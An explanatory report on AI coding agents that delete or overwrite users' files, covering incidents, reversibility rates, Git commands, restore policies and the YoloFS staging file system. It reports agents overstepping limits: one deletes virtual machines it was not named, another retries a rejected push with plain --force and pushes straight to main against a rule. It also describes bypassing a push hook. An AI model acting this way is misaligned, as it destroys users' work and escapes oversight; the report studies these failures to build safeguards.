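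Claude Code's rewind probably would not have helped. Claude Code has built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, but Zhong and colleagues list none for deleting them. The deletion therefore most likely ran through the shell, and Claude Code does not save copies of files deleted that way.

The only source for this account is one developer's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. TechRadar uses "allegedly" in its headline, and SC Media UK summarises TechRadar's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the account. The mechanism is plausible because deleting files through links is a long-known mistake, and Claude Code's own rewind once had the same problem.

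### A law professor's course notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a better outcome. He asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and the whole current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (6 November 2026). He came back from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, according to *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. By the study's categories, the agent belonged to the minority that recognised the harm and apologised.

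Baude recovered all the deleted files through Dropbox, which syncs a folder between the cloud and the user's devices. Such services normally sync deletions as well as edits, so a deleted file disappears everywhere. But they also keep deleted files on their own servers for a limited time, which made the recovery possible. If Baude had discovered the loss months later, the files might have been unrecoverable.

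The notes survived because an ordinary service, which Baude presumably used for other reasons, had copies that the agent's deletion didn't reach. No feature of the agent saved them. PocketOS, a software firm whose database and backups an agent deleted, also got help from an outside company. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* credits the firm's cloud provider, Railway, with the recovery.

This is also a first-person account, but it is stronger than the Reddit post because Baude wrote under his own name and published the conversation with Claude, including Claude's admission. Neither the conversation nor the news reports are an independent examination of the files, but Baude had little reason to invent a story that ended with nothing lost.

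### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report as saying that several hundred days of work were lost. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) states that the broadcaster, TV4, has postponed the season, which was due to start on 22 November, to 2027.

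TV4 confirmed the loss from the start but not the cause. A press officer described a technical breakdown and, Örn reported, did not know of any AI involvement. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, at first called the cause unclear and denied that an agent had acted on its own. After an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the denial five days after the first story, when many outlets had repeated the original claim. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had treated the claim as disputed on the first day.

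On the evidence so far, this case should not count as damage by an agent. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and both a named executive and an investigation contradict it. Some doubt remains because TV4 ran the investigation itself and the news reports include no technical evidence from either side.

The incident is still useful for judging recovery, because what happened after the deletion doesn't depend on who caused it. Mastiff had a backup, but it failed, which Lindqvist called the big problem. Nobody knows whether a backup works until someone tries to restore from it. The raw footage survived, so the editors can remake the season from the beginning, but nothing suggests that any of the finished edit was recovered. In a project like this one, backing up only the raw footage prevents the permanent loss of material that can't be filmed again, but most of the labour goes into the edit,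 and redoing it can take months.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Accounts like these cover only cases that ended in disaster. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated from ordinary use that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear to be irreversible. An agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, so even at this low rate, a long session could include a few irreversible actions.

If every call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, it has a 99.2% chance of being reversible. If the calls are also independent, so that one call says nothing about the next, the chance that all 200 calls in a run are reversible is 0.992 multiplied by itself 200 times:

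0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

The run has about an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible call. The chance is about 15% for a run of 20 calls and passes 50% at 87 calls.

Calls in the same run serve the same task, so they are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain runs. An agent that fixes a bug may read and edit files 200 times without doing anything irreversible, while an agent that answers customers' emails may send dozens of messages that nobody can take back.

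The result can change a great deal if irreversible calls cluster in a few runs. Suppose every run has 200 calls and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible, an average of 1.6 per run. If they all fall in one run out of 20, each of those runs has 32 of them, and the chance that a given run includes any is only 5%. The 80% figure is best read as a warning that a small rate per call can become a large one per run. Users whose agents mostly edit code should expect a lower number.

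An irreversible call can also be harmless. If a user asks an agent to send an invoice and it sends the right one to the right customer, the action is irreversible but is what the user wanted. Most irreversible calls may be like this. A reversible call can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it, for example if a wrong price stays in a file for a week and the staff use it.

Whether a call is reversible can also depend on facts outside the call. The command `rm notes.txt` looks the same whether the file has ten backups or none. Deleting Baude's notes would have seemed irreversible to anyone who didn't know about Dropbox. The television edit's backup had failed, but anyone unaware of that would have expected the edit to be easy to restore.

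Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, nearly all of which presumably do no damage, while the 40% in the study by Zhong and colleagues is a share of publicly reported harm, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Multiplying them would not give the chance that a run ends in permanent damage. To estimate that, someone would have to follow a large number of ordinary runs and record which ones caused harm and what the users managed to recover.

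## What can make a restore fail or destroy other work?

A saved copy is useful only if it still exists when someone needs it and restoring it doesn't destroy anything newer. Agents can delete the copy or overwrite newer work, often with the same Git commands that people use to undo mistakes.

### How Git commands erase work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its coding models, lists four commands that an agent might run in response to a simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch": `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and a forced push. `rm -rf` is a shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

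A hard reset and `git restore` both overwrite uncommitted edits. `git clean` deletes untracked files, and with `-x` it also deletes ignored files. A forced push replaces a remote branch with the local version. If a colleague has pushed commits that the local version lacks, those commits disappear from the remote branch. The colleague's clone usually still has them, so someone can put them back if the team notices in time.

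The table shows what the owner of the four files from the earlier example would lose. `report.md` is committed, `budget.csv` has uncommitted edits from this morning, `notes.txt` is untracked and `.env` is ignored.

| Command | Loss |
|---|---|
| `git restore .` | This morning's edits to `budget.csv`, unless the index has them |
| `git reset --hard` | This morning's edits to `budget.csv`, even if the index has them |
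| `git clean -fd` | `notes.txt` |
| `git clean -xfd` | `notes.txt` and `.env` |
| `git push --force` | Nothing in the folder, but possibly colleagues' commits on the remote copy |

An agent can sensibly run these commands after its first attempt at a task fails, because going back to the last commit looks like a quick way to start clean. But a hard reset followed by `git clean -xfd` leaves the owner with only `report.md` and last week's budget.

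An agent that makes commits needs write access to the `.git` folder, so it can usually damage the history without deleting the folder. `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` empties the reflog, and `git gc --prune=now` then removes every commit that no branch or other reference leads to. An agent might run both to free disk space, which would destroy the last copy of commits that an earlier hard reset had abandoned.

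A sandbox, which limits what an agent's commands can reach, may not prevent this. According to OpenAI, the Codex sandbox restricts file edits to the current workspace by default. That protects backups elsewhere on the machine, but `.git` is normally inside the workspace and needs a separate rule to protect it.

### When the agent finds edits it did not make

OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits during a run. Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted change, so the model may mistake the user's morning edits to `budget.csv` for leftovers from its own failed attempt. This error is easier to make late in a long session, when the harness may have removed the record of the model's earlier edits from the conversation.

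OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.3-Codex with a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting those edits. It also added instructions to Codex CLI for the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi reports scores of 66% for GPT-5-Codex, 76% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex. As thezvi points out, even the best model did not avoid the destructive action in 12% of cases. The test creates conflicts on purpose, so these figures don't measure failure rates in everyday work.

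OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the model has to revert its own changes after a long run and keep a simulated user's work intact. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on three newer models, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoidance, April 2026 card | Avoidance, July 2026 card | Exact undo of its own changes | User's work preserved during the undo |
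|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance but almost always failed the undo test. Its training had taught it to leave other people's edits alone during a normal task, but evidently not to separate them from its own when undoing its work. GPT-5.5 did far better, though it still managed an exact undo only about half the time. Codex no longer has an undo command, so users who ask it to undo its own work depend on this ability.

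The avoidance score then fell. In the July card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 and Sol scores 0.83. Both figures come from that card because GPT-5.5's score differs slightly between the two cards. OpenAI calls Sol's score "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. Luna's failure rate is 27%, more than double GPT-5.5's. The drop may be partly because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently.

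A model can get a high avoidance score even if it doesn't finish its task, so the July card also reports how often each model completed a difficult task correctly without overwriting anything it should have kept. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Sol's avoidance score was 0.83, so in 39% of cases it did no damage but didn't complete the task correctly.

### The deletions by GPT-5.6 in summer 2026

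OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, and within a week users reported lost files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that, by his own account, investor Matt Shumer lost nearly every file on his Mac. Shumer shared a screenshot of the agent running `rm -rf` and acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, in which Codex works directly on the computer.

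Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access without the sandbox or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. The model tried to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder, then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

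`$HOME` is a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. A model might change it for a single command and later run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up. By then the variable has its normal value again, so the command deletes the user's documents, settings and projects.

A deletion like this would also destroy the checkpoints of Claude Code and Hermes, which both products keep in the home directory.

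OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in the unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and documentation that directs users to safer settings. By 20 August it had fixed the fault, which Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) traces to a clean-up routine meant only for temporary folders.

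OpenAI had seen similar behaviour internally before the release. In one case in its card, a user allowed Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted their working folders. It later reported that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, but the absolute rate was low.

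OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did better in a different test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports destructive outcomes in 0.0% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work with deliberately confusing instructions. Both had 0.0% when OpenAI gave them its usual rules on when to ask the user for confirmation. The test covers email, browsing and project software, so it is weak evidence of whether a coding agent will overwrite a colleague's uncommitted edits.

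### Several agents in one project folder

The risk grows when more than one agent works in the same folder, because they share its files, its index and its current branch. Suppose agent A is fixing a bug while agent B writes documentation. If A gives up on its fix and runs `git reset --hard`, the command also discards B's uncommitted edits. If A runs `git add .` and commits, the commit includes B's half-finished pages along with the fix, and reverting it later removes both. Switching branches can also change files that B is editing.

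Confusion about ownership arises with agents as it does with human users, but more often, because agents edit quickly and may run for hours. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be particularly common when agents must clean up or revert files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing.

Git's own remedy is the worktree, a second working folder that belongs to the same repository but has its own files, index and current branch. A hard reset in one worktree does not change the files in the others. Nous Research recommends a separate worktree for each Hermes session, with checkpoints as an extra layer. But all the worktrees share one history, so an agent that damages the main `.git` folder affects all of them. Removing a worktree by force also deletes the uncommitted work in it, as may have happened on the virtual machine that Sol cleaned up.

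### An undo that emptied two repositories

In August 2026 a developer described on the blog of the software company Karakun how Claude Code had made a small mistake much worse by trying to undo it. The developer had asked for a script to tidy a configuration file, but the script had a bug and produced an invalid file. Claude wrote a test for the script, but loading the script in the test ran it for real. The script copied two repositories, put the broken configuration in both, committed it and pushed it to their main branches.

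When a build failed, Claude tried to revert the bad commits in a shallow clone, a copy that contains only the newest commit. To revert a commit, Git compares it with the commit before it and applies the opposite of the difference. The newest commit had changed only one file, but the shallow clone had no earlier commit to compare it with. Git therefore treated it as having created every file in the project, so reverting it would delete them all.

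Claude had used `--no-commit`, which prepares a revert without committing it so that someone can inspect the result first. Claude then committed and pushed the revert without inspecting it. One repository lost 151 files from its main branch and the other lost 723. Git reported no error because it had run the command correctly. Running `git diff --cached --stat` before the commit would have listed the deletions.

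Claude later switched to full clones and restored both repositories before telling the developer what had happened. It could restore them because the faulty reverts had only added commits, leaving the earlier ones in the remote history. One of the pushes had also triggered a new release of a live website, but the build failed and the hosting service kept the old version online, which the developer attributes to luck.

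The developer relied on a classifier that decides whether each shell command is safe to run. It let these commands through because importing a script, reverting a commit and pushing are all routine. They were dangerous because of the state of the repository, which the text of the commands doesn't show. The developer later replayed the original task five times, and each time the agent wrote a script that was safe to load. A mistake that happens this irregularly is hard to find by testing the agent beforehand.

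About two weeks later Claude ignored a different warning. It had rewritten a commit and tried to push it with `--force-with-lease`, an option that stops a forced push if the remote branch has changed unexpectedly. Git rejected the push, and Claude immediately repeated it with plain `--force`. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit.

### Restoring over later work

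A restore can also destroy later work even when the saved copy is intact and the command works as designed. Suppose an agent edits a file at ten, a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven, and at noon the owner restores the version from before ten. The restore removes both the agent's edit and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files that differed in character set and line endings. They tried three restore policies in four scenarios on each file, for a total of 48 observations. The first policy always put the whole saved file back. The second did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it for a person to resolve. The third was a three-way merge, which tries to remove the agent's edit and keep everything else. The results were the same for all four files.

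| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

In the fourth scenario the program could not save a copy beforehand, so it did not let the agent make the edit at all.

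In the 24 observations with later edits, the whole-file restore destroyed the newer work in all eight of its cases. The cautious policy destroyed nothing but repaired nothing, and the merge solved four of eight cases. Someone who only checked whether the file matched the saved copy would have rated the whole-file restore a complete success.

The experiment is small, and the four files are variants of one another, so the counts don't predict how often a merge will work on real documents. They do show that the outcome depends on the policy even in the simplest cases. Waghmare and Sufi also made the later edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens if someone saves a file between the check for newer changes and the restore. The cautious policy could still overwrite that work.

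### A three-way merge on three lines

Undoing an agent's edit with a three-way merge requires three versions of the file: the saved copy from before the edit, the version just after the edit, and the current file. The program compares the saved copy and the current file, line by line, with the version just after the edit. Where only one of them differs from that version, the program uses the one that differs. Where both differ from it in different ways, there is a conflict.

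Suppose an agent has changed "dollars" to "euros" in a notice about a fair, and the organiser has since moved the opening time.

| Saved copy | Just after the agent's edit | Current file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open at 10. | Doors open at 10. | Doors open at 9. | Doors open at 9. |
| Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. |
| Entry: 5 dollars. | Entry: 5 euros. | Entry: 5 euros. | Entry: 5 dollars. |

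In the first line, only the current file differs from the middle version, so the organiser's new time stays. In the last line, only the saved copy differs, so "dollars" comes back. Restoring the whole saved copy would have changed the opening time back to 10.

Now suppose the organiser raised the price instead.

| Saved copy | Just after the agent's edit | Current file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
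| Doors open at 10. | Doors open at 10. | Doors open at 10. | Doors open at 10. |
| Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. | Please bring a cup. |
| Entry: 5 dollars. | Entry: 5 euros. | Entry: 6 euros. | Conflict |

Both versions of the last line differ from "5 euros". The organiser may have meant 6 dollars and overlooked the wrong currency, or may have decided on 6 euros. The text doesn't show which, so a program should stop and ask.

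A merge can also finish without a conflict and still produce the wrong result. If the organiser had changed the first line to "Doors open at 9. Families pay 15 euros.", the merge would keep that line and restore "5 dollars" in the last one. The notice would then give prices in two currencies, and the program would report success. The same thing happens in code when a new function depends on something the agent added and the merge removes it.

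Many checkpoint systems don't save enough for a merge, because they copy the file only before the edit, and that supplies just one of the three versions needed. When the agent uses a built-in editing tool, the harness can also record what the tool wrote. After a shell command, the harness has to take a second snapshot before anyone else changes the file. Conductor's snapshots at the start and end of each turn would supply the versions before and after the edit, if nobody else edited the file during the turn.

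### Undoing a commit

Commits look safer to undo than loose files because Git records exactly what each one contains. Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing commits, using Git tools that agents can call through MCP, and ran each scenario on two small repositories. The usual way to undo the last commit and keep the files is `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back by one commit. After an ordinary commit, this command restored everything they measured.

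The soft reset failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. Git sometimes pauses while it combines two branches, for example so that a person can resolve a conflict, and keeps marker files in `.git` that record which branch it is merging. The agent's commit completes the merge, and Git removes the markers. The soft reset restored the branch, the index and the files in both repositories, but not the markers. The folder then looks as it did before, but if the owner finishes the work and commits, Git records an ordinary commit instead of a merge. The next time someone merges the same branch, Git may present the same conflicts again.

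In another scenario, a colleague made a commit after the agent's. `HEAD~1` means "one commit before the latest", so `git reset --soft HEAD~1` took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk, so no text was lost, but with `--hard` it would have disappeared from the folder as well. In both repositories, a guard prevented this mistake. Before resetting, it checked whether the latest commit was still the agent's, and if not, it left the branch alone.

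`git revert` avoids this trap if the user names the agent's commit by its identifier, because the identifier refers to the same commit regardless of what came later. It uses a three-way merge, so it also keeps later changes to other parts of the same files.

Clearing the index caused a smaller loss. If a file had one version in the index and a newer one in the folder, adding the file again after the agent cleared the index put the newer version in the index. The file in the folder was unharmed, but the owner's choice of what to commit was lost.

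### Hand edits in Kiro and Hermes

Kiro's editor follows the riskiest of the three policies. Kiro warns in its documentation that if a user edits a file by hand after the editor has saved a copy of it, restoring the checkpoint erases the user's edit. Restoring also erases changes made by a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, though these are easy to redo, unlike an hour of writing.

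Hermes is closer to the cautious policy, because `/rollback` normally skips files that have changed since Hermes last wrote to them. After each write, Hermes stores a hash of the file's contents, a short code that changes if any character does. Before a restore, it compares this hash with the file's current one.

This protects whole files, not single edits. If the agent has ruined forty lines of a file and the user has since corrected one typo in it, Hermes keeps both the correction and the ruined lines. Running a formatter on the file has the same effect because it also changes the hash. The restored project may also be inconsistent, with an old version of one file alongside a new version of another that relies on it.

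Hermes also saves the current state before it restores anything, so the user can reverse a mistaken restore. Kiro's page does not mention this protection. Hermes can show how a checkpoint differs from the current files before the user restores it, and it can restore a single file. If a restore erases an hour of writing, the copy made just before it matters most, because the user can recover hand edits even after overwriting them with `--all`.

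### Safeguards that do not depend on the agent's judgement

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to set up and the weakest. After the repositories were emptied, the developer who wrote for Karakun told the agent to use pull requests, which let someone check a change before it reaches the main branch. The agent did so for routine work. But in a staged emergency, with production supposedly down and a team waiting, it pushed straight to the main branch in two of seven runs. Both fixes were correct. The agent had read the rule and decided that the emergency justified an exception.

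Branch protection, a setting on the remote copy, blocks direct pushes to chosen branches no matter which program sends them. It would have stopped both the broken configuration and the deletions, because each would have needed a pull request and had to pass its automatic checks. But an agent usually pushes with its user's credentials, so the server applies the same rules to both. A user who wants to keep the right to push directly has to give the agent a separate account without that right.

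Git can run a program called a pre-push hook on the user's machine before every push. The developer's hook checks for an environment variable that Claude Code and Codex set in every command they start, and blocks the push if it finds one. This also catches pushes from inside a script, which a filter on the text of the agent's commands would miss. In 18 emergency runs with the hook in place, the main branch stayed unchanged. An agent can still get past the hook by deliberately removing the variable or adding `--no-verify`, so the hook protects only against poor judgement.

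A forced push can discard commits on the remote branch even with `--force-with-lease`, which checks only that the branch still matches the local record of it. Any program that fetches updates in the background, such as a code editor, refreshes that record without merging the new commits. In the developer's test, the push then went through and discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` makes Git also check that the local branch has incorporated the newest remote commit.

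The easiest way to protect unpushed work is to commit it just before each run. The user or the harness should make the commit, since the agent may skip it. Pushing the commit to a separate branch on a remote copy also protects it from damage to `.git`. Files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, need a backup that the agent's account cannot change, such as one on a service with its own login or on a disk that the user disconnects.

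The person or program running a restore can first save the current state and list what has changed since the agent's edit, then restore only the files with no newer changes. Files with newer changes need a merge, or a person who reads both versions. In Git, saving the state and listing the changes means committing to a temporary branch and running `git diff`, which takes perhaps a minute. Checking the list of changed files again after the restore would reveal an error such as the deletion of 723 files.

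## Can the file system hold an agent's changes until someone approves them?

Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until a person accepts or rejects them. If the person rejects them, nothing needs to be restored, because the real files never changed. Without staging, the files have to be restored after the damage, when a saved copy may be missing or someone may have since edited the file.

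The file system, the part of the operating system that stores files and carries out every read and write, is a good place to hold an agent's changes for approval. Editing tools, `sed` and Python scripts all go through it, so it can catch the changes that a harness misses. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built alongside their study of 290 reports, works this way. They built a new file system because the existing tools each lack something that agents need.

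### What Git, snapshots and layers leave out

Git checks a folder for changes only when someone runs a Git command. It has to scan the folder to find changes, and process and store every changed file to save them. Doing this after each of an agent's commands, for every file the agent can reach, would be slow. Git also leaves out ignored files and keeps its history where the agent can delete it.

The ZFS and Btrfs file systems can themselves save earlier versions of files. When a program changes part of a file, they write the new data to a free place on the disk and leave the old data where it was, a method known as copy-on-write. A saved version, called a snapshot, only has to record where the old data is, so it takes almost no time or space at first and grows only as files change.

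AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes a computer that keeps 23 Btrfs snapshots in a few gigabytes. If an agent deletes a project at three o'clock, the programmer can open the two o'clock snapshot like an ordinary folder and copy the project back. With Time Machine switched on, macOS also takes a snapshot every hour and keeps the last 24 hours of snapshots on the computer's own disk. AkitaOnRails argues that these snapshots would have let Matt Shumer recover almost everything he lost.

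The programmer has never needed these snapshots after an agent's mistake, so the setup is sensible but untested for that purpose. Snapshots are also stored on the same disk as the files they protect, so the programmer copies the files every night to a separate storage device on the home network.

Snapshots taken on a timer mix an agent's changes with those of the user and every other program, and they miss anything written and deleted between two snapshots. Rolling the whole file system back to two o'clock would also remove a letter the user wrote at half past two. Copying one folder out of a snapshot leaves everything else alone, so YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, a page on the project's website, is too strong when it describes rollback in ZFS and Btrfs as always destructive. But if the user and the agent both edited the copied folder, their changes are still mixed. ZFS and Btrfs also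 have their own disk formats, so people whose files are on another file system have to move them first.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, comes closer to staging. It puts an empty writable layer on top of the existing files, and programs see the two as one folder. When a program changes a file, OverlayFS copies it into the writable layer and changes the copy, while deleting a file adds a marker there that hides the original. The user can reject all of an agent's changes by discarding the writable layer.

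Undoing one command out of fifty is difficult because the upper layer contains only their combined result. Keeping each command's changes separate requires a new layer for each command, and looking up a file may then mean searching every layer. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS slowed as snapshots accumulated and failed at about 50, when the list of layers grew too long for the Linux kernel. Renaming a file also takes extra time and space because OverlayFS copies the whole file into the upper layer.

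### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS runs on top of the computer's existing file system, so users don't have to move their data. It starts each of the agent's commands in an environment where the YoloFS view appears as the entire disk, so the command can reach the real files only through YoloFS.

If a command changes `budget.csv`, for example, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store as file 1. It records in an in-memory table that the name `budget.csv` now refers to file 1, and it adds a line about the change to a journal. The agent's next command reads the new version, while the owner's programs, running outside YoloFS, still read the old one.

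YoloFS records a deletion in the table by pointing the name to nothing. It records a rename by pointing the new name to the old location, so it copies no data however large the file is.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. The table holds only the current state, so reading a file takes no longer after hundreds of snapshots than after one. If a later command changes a file already in the store, YoloFS writes a new numbered version and keeps the old one.

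The agent then gets a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to any earlier snapshot, an operation YoloFS calls "travel". When the work is finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies them with `yolo commit` or discards them with `yolo abort`. These commits are unrelated to Git commits. The agent can't commit or abort, because the kernel rejects those requests when they come from inside the agent's environment.

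### One session in the journal

The owner of the four files from the earlier example asks an agent to switch the budget to euros and tidy the folder. The agent first runs a script that replaces "USD" with "EUR" in `budget.csv`. Next it runs `tidy.sh`, which turns out to delete `notes.txt` and `.env`. The agent sees the two deletions in the list, travels back to the snapshot before them, and runs another script that converts the amounts. In simplified form, the journal then reads:

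| Line | Entry | What the name led to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `budget.csv` now leads to stored file 1 | The real file |
| 2 | Snapshot 1 | |
| 3 | `notes.txt` deleted | The real file |
| 4 | `.env` deleted | The real file |
| 5 | Snapshot 2 | |
| 6 | Travel to snapshot 1 | |
| 7 | `budget.csv` now leads to stored file 2 | Stored file 1 |
| 8 | Snapshot 3 | |

YoloFS carries out the travel in line 6 by rebuilding its table from line 1, the only change before snapshot 1. The table no longer has entries for `notes.txt` and `.env`, so both names refer to the real files again.

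Lines 3 to 5 stay in the journal, so the owner can still see that `tidy.sh` deleted two files, and the agent could travel forward to snapshot 2 if going back was a mistake. A ZFS rollback would have discarded everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of those deletions. When YoloFS later needs the state at snapshot 3, it reads the journal backwards, reaches the travel in line 6 and skips to snapshot 1, so only lines 1 and 7 affect the result.

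The owner reviews one changed file. Accepting the change replaces the real `budget.csv` with stored file 2. Rejecting it leaves all four files as they were before the session, including this morning's uncommitted edits, the untracked notes and the ignored `.env`.

### Why secrets need a block beforehand

Staging can only take back writes. Rejecting the changes doesn't undo a leaked password, so YoloFS also controls which files a command may open.

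The user can give any file or folder one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny everything. A file without its own rule follows the nearest folder above it that has one. When a rule requires asking, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

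Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project containing a malicious component. The build command looks harmless, so a user would probably approve it. But the component tries to read the user's SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers. YoloFS prompts the user for permission to read the key, which the user has good reason to refuse. The journal also records the blocked attempt, so the agent can find out why the build failed.

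In the published tests, the agent needed no permission to access files inside the project. With those settings, an agent could read `.env` unless the owner added a rule to block it. A rule that denies all access also stops the project's own program from reading its database password when the agent runs the program, so the owner may have to supply a harmless test password instead.

### Eleven commands with hidden effects

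Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice damage once they can see it. They wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as one that checks or formats code, also did something destructive. The destructive code was in a script the agent could read in some projects, and several scripts deep or inside a compiled program in others. The researchers did not tell the agent to look for damage.

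| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Damage held for the user to reject | Damage done to real files | Agent asked first | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Codex's apparent safety in this table depends on the user refusing its requests. Its sandbox had blocked each command, and Codex was asking to run the command outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

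With YoloFS, the agent caught damage that didn't fit the task. When a program that was supposed to check code deleted two files, the agent called this unusual and restored an earlier state of the files. In the other three projects, it noticed the damage but dismissed it as normal. One script copied source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for a step in publishing the program. Another replaced the settings and `.env` with default values, which the agent took for part of an installation.

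These three cases are the strongest reason to leave the final decision to the user. But the experiment ended before any user reviewed the changes, so it shows only that a user could still have rejected them. The damage also always came from a misleading command. An agent that deletes `notes.txt` because it mistakes the notes for junk would probably approve that deletion when it saw it in the list.

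The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to make unexpected effects easier to detect, which made the test easier for every agent. Two missing files are easy to notice in a project that small, but a real build can change thousands of files, and the same two deletions could be much harder to spot among them.

### Routine work with YoloFS

Users soon switch off a safeguard that interrupts their work, so Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 simple jobs, such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project. They counted how often an agent had to wait for the user.

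| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs done correctly | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Interruptions per job | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Most of the difference between the two Claude Code setups comes from work inside the project, where Claude Code with YoloFS never interrupted the user and Claude Code alone did so 0.8 times per job. Outside the project the figures were close, at 0.9 and 1.1 respectively. Codex matched YoloFS by letting commands write freely inside its sandbox, which avoids questions to the user but leaves the project's files unprotected.

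The count excludes the final review because the agent has finished by then. YoloFS users answer one larger question instead of many small ones, and how much protection they get depends on how well they answer it.

YoloFS is only slightly slower than Ext4, a standard Linux file system. It read and wrote a large file at within 2% of Ext4's speed. In a longer test on the Linux source code, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to apply more than 100,000 files at the end.

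It runs only on Linux, and the published version supports two kernel versions. The agents in the tests used models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models may recognise more of the damage, but the tests didn't include any.

### When the real files change during the session

Staging also has a problem with later work. Suppose the owner corrects a figure in the real `budget.csv` while the agent is working on its staged copy. When the owner accepts the agent's changes, YoloFS replaces the real file with the staged one. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems and describe no check for this case, so the owner's correction would apparently be lost.

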